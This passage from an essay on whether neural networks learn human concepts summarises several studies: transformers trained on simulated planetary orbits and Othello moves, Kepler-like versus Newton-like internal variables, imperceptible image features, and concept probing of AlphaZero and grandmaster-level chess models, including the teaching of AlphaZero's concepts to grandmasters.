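Research on colour words uses a fairer standard because it tests human categories against human perception. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes work that treats words as a compressed code for meanings. This work represents the meaning of each colour as a distribution over similar colours, based on how well people can tell them apart. Shani's result shows that the best categories for a language model's vectors differ from people's, but not which would give a shorter description of birds and furniture.

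### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A network's concepts can be hard to identify even when we know exactly what generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

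Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics by briefly training it on a new task, reporting the force on each planet. A network that already computed forces should learn this quickly, but the transformer's answers were poor. The researchers then searched for a short formula that matched its answers on each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not include distance. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

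That comparison may have been too demanding. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a small planet's path around a star barely depends on its mass, so a record of positions provides little information about that mass. The simulations also left out the pull between planets.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network started training with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct its own errors. They then varied how many past positions of a single planet the network could use, and tested how well a weighted sum of its internal values predicted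 the force or the shape of the orbit.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions in memory, the network computed something very close to Newton's force. With 100, it computed the size and direction of an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had done decades before Newton, and it made better long-range predictions because fitting a whole curve reduces the effect of noise. Both sets of variables are human concepts, and the amount of memory determined which set the network used.

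A preference for short programs would not clearly favour Newton's description over Kepler's on these data either. If the strength of the sun's pull is known, both descriptions need four numbers to specify a planet's orbit in a plane. Newton's uses two for position and two for velocity, and Kepler's uses the ellipse's size, elongation and direction, plus the planet's place on it. Each also needs a short rule for how the planet moves. If the planets pulled on one another noticeably, their paths would not be exact ellipses, and Kepler's description would need a growing list of corrections.

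Vafa and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares. They trained networks on lists of moves, and the next moves the networks rated most likely were legal about 90% of the time. But on new tasks, the networks tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares but still got the set of legal moves right. Boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones two turns later, so a program that predicted whole games perfectly would have to distinguish them.

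### Patterns that people cannot see

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers use some patterns that people cannot see. Researchers already knew that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier label a picture of a dog "cat". Ilyas and colleagues altered many pictures this way, gave each the label the classifier now chose, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the training labels would have looked wrong to a person, but the new network labeled ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance.

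The faint patterns must therefore be present in real photographs of cats and help to predict the label. They could be some of the many weak regularities that make an accurate model long, and the model could still contain a variable for cats that people would recognise.

### Concepts inherited from people

Most of the evidence that learned concepts match human ones comes from networks trained on data that people produced. A language model learns to predict how people use words such as "tree". Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, and even unlabelled photographs usually show what someone thought worth photographing. If two networks agree after such training, they may have found the same structure in the world or picked up the same concepts from people.

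Mahner, Roth and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of labels. They compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training pictures but different tasks. The dimensions of networks that classified objects or scenes were the most widely shared, and those of the network that removed noise from pictures were the least. We would expect this if human categories caused some of the agreement, although classifying objects may also require a network to learn more about them.

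A match between a network's concepts and human ones is stronger evidence when the network had no human examples, and a mismatch is stronger evidence when it had many. VGG-16 learned from pictures sorted into 1,000 human categories, yet relied more than people do on colour and shape. Liu's networks arrived at forces and ellipses without human text or labels, though the researchers had helped them by recording clean coordinates with the sun at the centre.

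AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath and colleagues report in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that simple functions of its internal states accurately predict many human chess concepts. Such a function could compute a concept that AlphaZero does not use. But the researchers also broke the internal states into factors, using a method that was given no concepts to look for, and people could make sense of several of those factors.

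A match between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones is stronger evidence than a match in a language model, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. But people invented the rules, and the program received a board already divided into squares and pieces. AlphaZero also learned to win rather than to predict, and a program that only predicted chess games might need different concepts.

Networks may also move further from human concepts as they get better at a game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. If half of the positions have the feature, 50% is no better than guessing. The deeper layers are closer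 to the output, so the network may turn human concepts into something else before it selects a move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An unfamiliar concept is less of a problem if people can learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal states for directions that distinguished the moves it chose from weaker alternatives. They kept the directions that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then used chess positions that illustrated each concept as puzzles.

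Four grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. They first tried to find the best moves on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. If the puzzles were divided equally among the three stages, that is one to five more correct answers per person. Practice or luck could explain some of the improvement.

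The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition or a name for what AlphaZero was tracking. This suggests that people might be able to understand unfamiliar variables in a program without reading its code. However, these were some of the best chess players in the world, and they may have found the right moves without acquiring the same concept as AlphaZero. The researchers had also discarded any concept that the other network could not learn, so the experiment does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.
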